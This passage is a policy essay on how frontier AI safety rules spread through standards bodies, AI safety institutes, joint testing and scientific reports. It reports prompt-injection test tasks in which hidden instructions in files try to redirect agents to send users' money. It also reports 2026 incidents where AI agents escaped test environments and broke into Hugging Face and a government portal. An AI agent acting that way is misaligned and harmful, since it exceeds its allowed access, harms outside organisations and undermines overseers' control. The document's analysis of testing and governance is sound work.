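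Vietnam is a good test of this argument because people have often compared its law to China's. In 2018, a year after a similar Chinese law took effect, Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law that makes some foreign companies store data locally. But the Vietnamese government already wanted control, and had banned online criticism of the state by decree in 2013. China's law may have offered a convenient way to get more control without being the reason Vietnam wanted it. That would still count as diffusion, since Vietnam might otherwise have written a different law.

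The origins of AI labelling rules are even harder to trace. China has required labels on some synthetic media since 2023, and the EU's AI Act has its own labelling requirements. A country that now requires labels could be following China or the EU, or just reacting to a rise in deepfakes.

A foreign law that shared some of the more unusual features of China's system would be more convincing evidence. Examples include a requirement to register algorithms with the power to "mobilise" society, and a chatbot test that sets a minimum refusal rate for one set of questions and a maximum for another. If a WAICO member adopted these features after sending its officials to Shanghai, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

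Even then, the country would have copied China's content controls, because China has no binding duty on frontier safety to copy. China could still have a large effect abroad, without persuading any other government, by requiring its own developers to test for weapons and hacking abilities before they release a model's weights. Everyone who downloads these models now gets the censorship built into them, and would also get the benefit of the testing.

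## What do international standards bodies add?

International standards bodies can give dozens of countries the same technical text without any parliament copying a foreign law. So far they have done little of this for frontier AI. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company organises its work on AI and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Europe's first standard under the AI Act covers high-risk systems. Several projects on generative and frontier AI were under way in 2026, but an international standard often takes about three years to develop.

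### Who writes the standards

The most important body for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and the IEC each have one member per country, usually the national standards body. Each country that takes part fully in a committee has one vote.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, so its members are governments, although companies can join and submit proposals. The IEEE, an association of engineers, lets individuals and companies write standards directly and has published several on ethics in system design. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC bring together national standards bodies and share an AI committee called JTC 21. A third European body, ETSI, began by setting telecommunications standards and has companies as direct members.

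NIST and TC260, the American and Chinese organisations that people often associate with AI standards, are not their countries' ISO members. The American member is ANSI, a private non-profit. NIST is a government laboratory that writes guidance and sends experts to the committees. In 2025 it also began preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it gives standards bodies to develop.

NIST's main AI document is its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a companion on generative AI followed in 2024, covering twelve areas of risk and suggesting more than two hundred actions. NIST also publishes "crosswalks", tables that match its framework to other countries' documents and to international standards. A company that already follows one document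 can use them to see how much of another it has covered.

A government agency, the Standardization Administration, represents China in ISO. TC260, one of the many domestic committees under the agency, wrote the test that Chinese chatbots must pass. TC260 follows the ISO and IEC committee on information security, while a different Chinese committee follows SC 42, the international AI committee. A Chinese AI standard therefore has no automatic route from TC260 to SC 42.

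Standards bodies can quickly turn national texts into standards when they choose to. The UK government published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. By April, ETSI had issued a technical specification based on the code, and it later produced a full European standard. British wording thus reached the rest of Europe without a UK law that other countries could copy.

### From proposal to publication

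In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, as w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reported. The proposal builds on testing toolkits that the Singaporean government had already developed for companies at home. Under ISO's usual procedure, it would go through five stages:

1. Proposal: the countries on the committee vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and several must promise to supply experts.
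2. Working draft: the experts write a text together.
3. Committee draft: countries send in comments, and the experts revise the text until no important member still firmly opposes it.
4. Draft international standard: members have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.
5. Final draft: members have eight weeks for a last vote, with the same thresholds. They can skip this vote if the previous draft passed without technical changes.

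The limit on votes against lets a minority block a draft. If eight of thirty voting committee members oppose a draft, it fails even if the other twenty-two support it, because eight is more than a quarter of the votes. In such a vote, the United States or China could block a standard with seven allies, but not alone.

ISO (2026) lists a 36-month schedule for one new proposal on evaluating security and privacy. If Singapore's proposal took as long, the standard would come out in 2029.

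### How a voluntary document gains force

Nobody has to follow an ISO standard just because ISO published it. Standards become harder to ignore in several ways.

One thing international standards bodies add is a route to national adoption. For example, SC 42's standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, became EN ISO/IEC 22989 when the European bodies adopted it, and in Slovenia it is SIST EN ISO/IEC 22989. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025* (2025) lists a 2025 public consultation by Slovenia's standards body on an amendment that adds terms for generative AI. CEN's members have to adopt European standards and withdraw conflicting national ones. These members include the standards bodies of Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and Serbia, so a text written to support EU law can become a national standard in countries where that law does not apply. This is the shallowest depth of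 adoption, shared wording, because the national version is still voluntary.

Customers can make a standard compulsory by contract. A hospital buying software may accept bids only from certified firms. Dhiman writes that NIST's framework is increasingly an expected baseline at American agencies and in procurement. It has kept this role even though President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that promoted it.

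Laws can also refer to standards. Colorado's original AI Act gave companies a legal defence if they followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, until the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026. California's SB 53, which is more relevant to frontier models, requires developers to publish a framework that explains how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. New York's and Illinois's laws require this too. If a good standard for frontier models appeared, developers covered by these laws would have to explain publicly whether and how they had used it, though they could still decide not to follow it.

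The EU gives standards much more legal weight. Once the European Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. This "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If a Brazilian company selling hiring software in Germany follows the standard, for example, a German regulator has to show that the software breaks the law. If the company does not follow the standard, it has to make its own case that it complies. Providers may ignore the standards and interpret the Act themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, but a cautious lawyer will usually prefer the standard.

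#### The WTO rule

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give governments another reason to use international standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base compulsory technical rules for products on the relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. A rule that follows the international standard is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

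In 2002, the EU lost a WTO case because it had not based one of its rules on an international standard. The rule allowed only one species of fish, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". Peru, which exported a different species, argued that the EU should have used an international food standard that allowed other species to use the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines".

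This rule is weaker for frontier AI than it looks. The agreement covers goods, and most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. The WTO's separate agreement on services says much less about standards. The goods agreement applies more clearly to AI inside a medical device or a robot. The rule also applies only to governments that decide to regulate, so a country that places no duties on frontier developers doesn't violate it. Enforcement is also poor. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can usually block the ruling by appealing.

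The rule could still matter to a country drafting its own testing requirement for AI products. If Singapore's proposal became an international standard, that country would be legally safer using it than inventing a different test. Singapore, which has preferred voluntary rules at home, could in this way influence binding rules elsewhere.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 and is the first international standard for AI that organisations can be certified against. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records through which an organisation controls its work. It has the same structure as ISO's management system standards for product quality and information security.

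The main requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation has to work out what it uses AI for and who is affected, put managers in charge, assess risks and plan for them, provide staff and resources, carry out the plan, check its performance, and fix what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records about training data and giving staff a way to raise concerns. The organisation chooses the controls that fit its risks and justifies leaving out the rest. It also has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society.

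An auditor from a certification company reads an organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether people follow them. If the organisation passes, it usually gets a certificate for three years, with a shorter audit every year. The certificate covers only the part of the organisation named in it. The one Amazon's cloud division announced in November 2024 covered four services.

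Suppose that before releasing any model, a developer requires a committee to review tests of whether it can help with biological weapons. The auditor asks for the minutes, which show that the committee met, read the test results, decided that the risk was acceptable and recorded its reasons. The developer has followed its procedure and can pass the audit. But the tests may have been too easy, or the committee may have accepted a risk that most people would not. The auditor does not repeat the tests, and the standard sets no maximum level of risk. Dhiman points out that it leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

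A certified developer can therefore release a dangerous model without breaking the standard. It can also train several new models between annual audits. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, but in 2026 its agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Nobody had certified that those environments were secure enough to hold a highly capable model.

The certificate does have some value. A company that has never decided who is responsible for its AI systems will struggle to get one, and a customer learns that an outsider has looked at the company's records. It could also make a better test more useful, because a developer with reliable records and clear responsibilities is more likely to notice a bad result and act on it. But the number of certificates would be a poor measure of how far frontier safety has spread.

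#### Why the EU turned it down

An agreement between CEN and ISO lets Europe adopt an international standard in full, and the European Commission says it prefers to use international standards where possible. But the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the system.

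ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the harm's severity. Under ISO's definition, launching six months after a rival and having a dangerous model are both risks to a developer, and managers can trade one against the other. A regulator that cares about harm to the public has good reason to want a different definition, even though ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider their effects on other people.

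The most widely known international AI standard was thus unsuitable for the most detailed AI law, and Europe wrote its own.

### Europe's first AI Act standard

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. Its progress was slow:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requested AI standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
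| Mid-2025 | The Commission revised its request and moved the deadline to August 2026 |
| Late 2025 | Draft EN 18286 went out for public comment |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopted and published it |
| 14 October 2026 | It gained legal effect through the *Official Journal* |

Most of these dates come from a presentation that the Council of the European Union published and from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard took 38 months from the first request to publication and another three to take legal effect.

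EN 18286 covers one of the ten subjects on which the Commission asked for standards. The others include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, Kroet (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC already expected to work into 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subjects, the tight timetable, the unusual size and diversity of JTC 21, and the lack of existing international work corresponding to parts of the AI Act. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

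A European standard normally goes through public comment, revision and then a formal vote by national bodies. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the most delayed AI standards by skipping the formal vote if the response at the comment stage was positive, a step they called exceptional. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on such a standard would be dealt with in its next version, so a company that spotted a mistake might have to wait until then to see it corrected.

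If a finished standard is inadequate, the Commission can refuse to list it. It can also write its own "common specifications", which give the same legal presumption. In early 2026 it said it was not planning to do so for AI.

### What exists for frontier models

Schwab and colleagues found that no harmonised standard covers general-purpose models, and this is still true. EN 18286 gained legal effect after their July 2026 cut-off, but it covers only high-risk systems.

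The AI Act would allow such a standard, because Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models and their developers' duties (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But standards bodies begin a harmonised standard only when the Commission asks for one, and all ten subjects in its request concern high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to see how the Code of Practice worked first (*EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*). That could leave developers without a standard until at least 2030.

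The Commission is probably right to wait before asking for a standard, even though this leaves developers without a presumption of conformity. The Code's drafters took about ten months, compared with 38 for EN 18286, and the Code includes duties for which no published standard describes a test. If the Commission had asked for a standard in 2023, the committee would have had to decide how to evaluate AI agents when companies had few of them.

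Projects elsewhere vary in how closely they relate to frontier safety, and the closest is American. In June 2026 INCITS, a committee that develops information technology standards under ANSI's rules, invited people to help write a standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists cyberattacks and biological threats among the dangers. INCITS also organises American participation in SC 42, so the standard could later become a US proposal for an international one. It could have an effect in the United States sooner, because developers covered by California's law would have to explain how they incorporate it.

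Singapore's proposal covers testing generative AI systems in general. A shared method would make results from different laboratories easier to compare, but a method for testing whether a customer service chatbot answers reliably may not show whether a model can break into a computer network.

Another proposal, ISO/IEC NP 26200, covers the evaluation and governance of large language models, and voting on it closed in December 2025. It excludes proprietary models and concentrates on open ones, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP 26200*. The leading American models are proprietary, so a standard with that scope would miss most frontier models. SC 42 members also began voting in October 2024 on guidance about the risks of generative AI, which Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568* lists as a technical specification. The guidance would describe sources of risk and possible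 controls. A technical specification needs less agreement than a full standard.

SC 42 has published a guide to AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, which follows the structure of ISO's general risk management guide and adds advice on AI. Under both guides, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, decides which are acceptable and treats the rest. These steps are sensible for a frontier developer too, but working out how to do each one is difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers and researchers have applied established risk management to frontier AI only to a limited extent, and lists unsolved problems at every stage.

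That gap suggests that standards are missing partly because the knowledge needed to write them is missing. A committee can standardise a crash test because engineers know how to build a dummy and measure the force on its neck. Nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model would resist being shut down, so a committee has no established method to standardise.

### Can committees keep up?

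Standards committees are slow compared with AI development. EN 18286 was published 38 months after it was requested. Training compute doubles every six months, so the largest training runs grew about eighty-fold in that time.

The European Commission has admitted that slow standard-setting is a problem beyond AI. In October 2026 it proposed changes intended to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It wants clearer deadlines, more use of outside specifications, and a way for companies to rely on unfinished standards while they wait. A standard requested when ChatGPT came out would still have taken until late 2026 to finish if the process took four years.

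Defenders of international standards bodies can reply that some parts of a standard go out of date slowly. Requirements to keep test records, protect evaluators from pressure and report how much effort went into a test will still make sense for next year's models, although a list of test questions may be useless by the time it is published. A standard for frontier AI should therefore set these requirements and leave the questions to an organisation that can change them every few months, such as an AI safety institute.

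Committees can also publish faster by requiring less agreement, as ETSI did with its specification on AI security. But the slower steps let national bodies check the text, and when CEN and CENELEC skipped the formal vote, those bodies lost their last chance to reject it. If following the standard gives companies a legal presumption of compliance, a mistake in it can protect a company that should have been found non-compliant.

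### Who attends, and who leads

Critics also object that large companies write the standards. Standards bodies don't pay most of the experts, and the work takes years of meetings, so experts whose employers cover the cost have an advantage. A multinational can also place experts on several countries' committees through its local offices, which weakens the protection that one vote per country is supposed to give.

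The dispute over who dominates JTC 21 shows how hard such questions are to settle. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee. The Commission replied with a survey of JTC 21's experts, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The two accounts may differ because of how people were classified, since an "independent" expert could be a retired professor or a consultant who works mainly for a large company such as Microsoft.

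Outsiders cannot easily check whom the committee's experts work for. The committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings should not reveal others' identity or affiliation. Drafts are confidential until the public comment stage. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no official statistics on whom the members represent.

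Who leads a group tells us more about influence than a headcount does, because one engineer who writes the first draft may affect a text more than ten academics who attend twice a year. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 group that handled EN 18286, and the European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this participation, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for all their standards work, not only AI.

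The Commission declined to apply its own conflict-of-interest rules because they would exclude the companies that build AI. The Commission is right that a committee without those companies would know too little. Disclosure would be a better remedy, because the public would know who employs each expert and the committee would keep the expert's advice.

On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews finished standards, and suggested ways for it to push standards bodies to be more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The EU's highest court has held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The Commission reads that ruling as covering only standards it has listed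 in the *Official Journal*, so the public can see those standards but not the discussions that led to them.

#### American and Chinese participation

The United States and China both take SC 42 seriously. ANSI has run its secretariat since the committee began in 2017, so the United States helps organise the work and nominate the chair. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Its first chair, Wael William Diab, was an American nominee who worked for the Chinese company Huawei. In the early years a NIST scientist led the working group on data, and a Chinese expert led the one on computational methods.

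These details make it hard to say that one country controls the committee. They also show that an expert's country may be a poor guide to the expert's interests. Committee posts bring some influence over the agenda and pace of work, but a draft still needs broad support from other countries.

China has been more prominent at the ITU. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance, and that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. This could reinforce the Beijing effect, because a government that has bought Chinese cameras can cite a UN standard that fits them. However, this evidence is about surveillance rather than frontier safety.

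Poorer countries are in a weaker position because, although they can join ISO and vote, sending experts to every meeting for three years is expensive. The EU has spent over €7 million on a programme to support more than 900 European standards experts, or nearly €8,000 each, and few African governments could match that. Country rankings can hide this difference. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, rates countries' capacity to set AI standards partly from SC 42's membership lists, and counts an international standard adopted word for word as a national one. A country can therefore do fairly well on those measures without having helped write any standard.

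Small countries may nevertheless benefit more from international standards than from copying the EU's or California's law. Although Singapore has no frontier developer, it hosted SC 42's meeting in April 2026 and put its own testing method on the agenda, but it had no comparable way to amend the EU's AI Act.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

A technical committee can agree on how to measure a danger, but its members have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. This problem already arises in standards for high-risk systems. Engineers can measure how often hiring software rejects women and men, but which differences are unfair is a legal and moral question.

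Frontier models raise the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose researchers ask 200 people with no training in biology to plan a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half can use a new model and half can use only the internet. Twelve succeed with the model and five without it. A standard can specify how to choose the participants, how long to give them, how hard the researchers must try to get round the model's refusals, and who marks the answers. It can also require the developer to report the uncertainty, which is large with so few successes. But it cannot show whether an increase of seven percentage points is acceptable, because that depends on what people would gain from the model, how bad an attack would be and who would bear the risk.

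The usual reply is that legislators should set the aim and standards committees should supply the method. The EU has taken this approach to product safety since 1985. Under its checklist, harmonised standards should have reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. This division works when the law is clear about the aim. For frontier models, neither the AI Act nor the American state laws specify a maximum level of risk, and the EU's code lets developers propose their own. If a committee set that limit in a standard, it would be making the decision that legislators had avoided, in meetings the public cannot attend.

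A standard without a pass mark would still be useful. If every developer had to run the virus trial in the same way, regulators in Brussels, Seoul and Sacramento could compare the results and still set different limits. A common method would also make mock compliance harder, because a developer could no longer pass by designing an easy test. Governments that want such a standard first have to agree on which tests work, and they can learn that only by running the tests on real models.

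## Do shared testing and scientific reports spread safety practice?

Shared testing has changed how governments examine AI models, but has had much less effect on the companies that build them. Since 2023 about a dozen governments have set up bodies to test advanced AI, and these bodies now share software, methods and some results. Scientific reports have also given governments a common list of dangers. But almost none of the testing bodies can make a developer fix a dangerous model, and their first common guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for frontier safety.

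### Copies of the British institute

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where it was hosting the first international AI safety summit. The year before, it had decided to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that ChatGPT then raised doubts about whether that was enough. They point out that the UK lacks both America's influence over AI companies and the EU's power to shape markets. It needed neither of these, nor a new law, to set up an institute and host a summit.

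The United States announced an institute the same week as Britain. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024, and then France, India and Australia. Most of them also used the British name, "AI Safety Institute". That is good evidence of borrowing, because a government can test models under any name.

Governments that set up AI safety institutes copied the name more closely than the functions. The British institute tests frontier models before and after release. The American one, part of NIST, also writes guidance. Singapore's is based at a university and builds testing tools, while France's coordinates existing laboratories. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one Canadian body runs academic research programmes and another does government-directed research. The EU gave the work to its AI Office, which is also a regulator.

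In November 2024 ten of these bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China has a counterpart but is not a member. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations", and the network has no power over companies. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then the British and American institutes had dropped "Safety" from their names.

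### Testing agents in nine languages

The network has published three joint tests. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, included tests of chat models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes these tests. The third and largest, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

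Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. Two models, called A and B in the report, each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained an attacker's hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was innocent but easy to do unsafely, such as publishing a file of social media posts, one of which contained a password. All the tools were fake, so the models could do no real damage.

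Model A passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, with results from 33 to 57 percent depending on the language. Model B averaged 23 percent. In the earlier test of chat models, the best scores reached about 99 percent, though the models and tasks were different. Scores were slightly higher in English than in the other languages overall, but not consistently.

These scores make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request, and in the third group it also failed if it could not get a tool to work. In the English tests, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. The score therefore combines harmful behavior with incompetence, and a more capable model could score higher without being more likely to refuse a criminal request.

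Two other models also judged each attempt, and the researchers compared their judgments with those of human markers. The better judge disagreed with the humans on about 23 percent of tasks (roughly 36 of 156), and the other on about 28 percent. The models were usually too lenient. They disagreed with the humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so automatic marking worked worst in languages that large developers are likely to check least.

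#### What the testers disagreed about

Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. The testers could not always agree on whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because it had partly complied, but some AI judges passed it.

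France objected to the judges' instructions. Each judge had to decide whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew, and then assess what the agent did. France wrote a version that dropped the first question and added one about whether the tools had worked, which helps distinguish an agent's incompetence from its caution.

Translation also caused problems. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

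The UK led the other part, on hacking. British, European and Australian testers tried two openly released models, E and F, on 119 hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop produced almost no extra successes. Model E got worse when the testers made its answers more random, while Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's short web account, *International joint testing exercise*, mistakenly swaps the two models.

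All these models are now old and weak, so their scores are a poor guide to current AI. The lessons about method, which was the stated purpose of the exercise, have lasted better.

#### Who ran the models

| Participant | Main contribution | Ran models? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the fraud and leak tests | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Led the hacking tests | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Helped run the hacking tests | Yes |
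| Australia | Helped run the hacking tests, translated and marked | Yes |
| France | Supplied tasks and rewrote the judges' instructions | Yes |
| South Korea | Tried different settings and model sizes | Yes |
| Japan | Translated, marked and checked Singapore's English results | None recorded |
| Canada | Translated, marked and helped analyse the hacking results | None recorded |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated, marked and helped analyse the hacking results | None recorded |

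The United States did not take part.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied who did what in all three exercises. The countries that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya went from marking answers in the second exercise to writing its own tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and designed the scoring. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the pattern. Either country may have preferred not to run models.

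This division of work matters a great deal to a government that wants to check a developer's claims. Kenyan researchers have learned to write a good test, but the exercises do not show that they could repeat it on next year's model without help. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. They found no later exercise by the whole network. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) does describe one that South Korea and Singapore ran together.

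### How software spreads a method

The British institute gives away a program called Inspect for testing AI models, and Singapore has a similar one called Moonshot. Both come with many public tests installed. A researcher in Nairobi who downloads Inspect gets the questions, scoring rules and default settings, and then has to choose a model and pay for the computing. Each default is a small decision about method, such as how many attempts an agent gets before the tester records a failure. Most users will keep the defaults because changing them takes work.

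In the hacking tests, European and Australian officials used an American agency's version of a public test, with code that adapted it to the British software. No legislature in these places had to approve the method.

Shared software also spreads mistakes. Depending on the model and the test, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the hacking tasks they failed. If several governments use the same faulty environment, they will all underestimate a model in the same way, and their matching results will look like independent confirmation.

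The network has also begun to write common rules for testing. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement, which NIST also posted on the US government's website. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them, along with questions members had not settled. Members agreed that testers should state their purpose and make their work repeatable, but not on whether a test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm.

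In July 2026 the network completed its first full guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside testers who use existing tests, and it takes them through these steps:

1. Decide why you are testing and define exactly what you want to measure.
2. Choose a test that measures it, and check that the model has not already seen the answers.
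3. Write down how you will ask the questions and score the answers.
4. Try to get the model's best performance, so that you don't mistake a badly worded question for a weak model.
5. Compare a sample of the automatic scores with human judgements.

The last step deals with the problem the judges had in 2025. But the guidance does not cover agents in any depth, and it omits attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps a novice do something dangerous, and tests of how a model tends to behave. A government worried about biological weapons or loss of control would want most of these. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

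The guidance builds on a NIST document and refers to the EU's code of practice, which requires developers' tests to be valid and repeatable. A developer that has signed the code could use the network's method to show that its tests meet this requirement. An American method that no American law requires would then help companies comply with a European law.

### A common account of the dangers

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired since it began. More than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. China supported the second edition, but the United States, which had supported the first, declined to.

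The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies, which probably helps it attract so many governments. A country can accept that models may help people make weapons without promising to regulate anyone. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), for example, presents the report as evidence for policymakers and names the Australian on the report's advisory panel.

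The clearest case of governments adopting this shared language comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the introductory part of the EU's AI Act, which credits it to "international approaches". EU negotiators reached their deal on the Act a month after the summit, so they almost certainly took the wording from the declaration. The introduction creates no duties, but it helps explain what the Act means by systemic risk. The EU's code also requires developers to assess loss of control.

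At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers identified severe risks from AI that could escape human oversight or help with chemical or biological weapons, and companies made separate safety pledges. China's first national AI safety framework that September covered similar dangers, though its drafters may have drawn on other sources.

The Carnegie Endowment defended California's law by using the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. That idea came from the first full edition of the scientific report, in January 2025. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel made much the same point, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). These documents are not fully independent, because Bengio chaired the report, helped write the EU's code and co-chairs the UN panel. Some of the agreement between them may therefore come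 from him.

The summits have since moved away from safety. The 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the 2026 summit in Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit. The safety report was still discussed in Delhi. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session on it with Singapore's minister and the head of the British institute. But a government could attend for investment without discussing dangerous models.

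### What the 2026 incidents did that reports could not

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many governments learned of the same events within weeks.

Members of the US Congress responded by demanding urgent action, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In September the European Commission questioned developers about their security, and the White House announced its voluntary accord with six companies. Ortutay reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) that Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics in June but had not reached personal information.

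The timing suggests that shared evidence can prompt several governments to act at once, but this is not policy diffusion, because the governments were mostly reacting to the same events. Their responses also differed. The Commission used existing powers, while the White House asked for promises. Governments copying one another would more likely have produced similar duties or wording.

The two processes can still work together. After a frightening incident, a government has a reason to act but no draft law, so it may look for another country's law to copy. The British institute also supplied some of the evidence by publicly reporting nineteen events from its own test runs. The UK's decision to set up a testing body may therefore have influenced governments that never considered setting up their own.

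Governments can also agree on what happened and disagree about why. Some critics blame ordinary security failures at the companies. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, also sees flaws in the way governments oversee AI. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has forty members from all regions, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the Hugging Face case, as world leaders met in New York. The panel accepts that people overlooked basic security, but its graver concern is that current training can give agents goals of their own. A government that blames poor security will want better barriers around the tests, while one that blames the training will want developers to change how they train the model.

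The incidents had a faster effect on at least one developer. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and delayed a release for customers everywhere because its own researchers had safety concerns. OpenAI had changed its conduct, but no country's rule had spread, and the company could decide for itself when to start again.

### Testing without the power to act

Eleven of the twenty middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body that evaluates AI. Only one of these bodies, the European AI Office, has enforcement powers. If the British institute finds a model dangerous, it can tell the company and the public, but it cannot stop the release.

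Few binding rules support these bodies. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation in the study, only six are binding, and only two of those apply to the companies that build the models, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Another 23 set up institutes, toolkits or similar arrangements without requiring any testing. Governments have generally built the capacity to test models before making tests mandatory.

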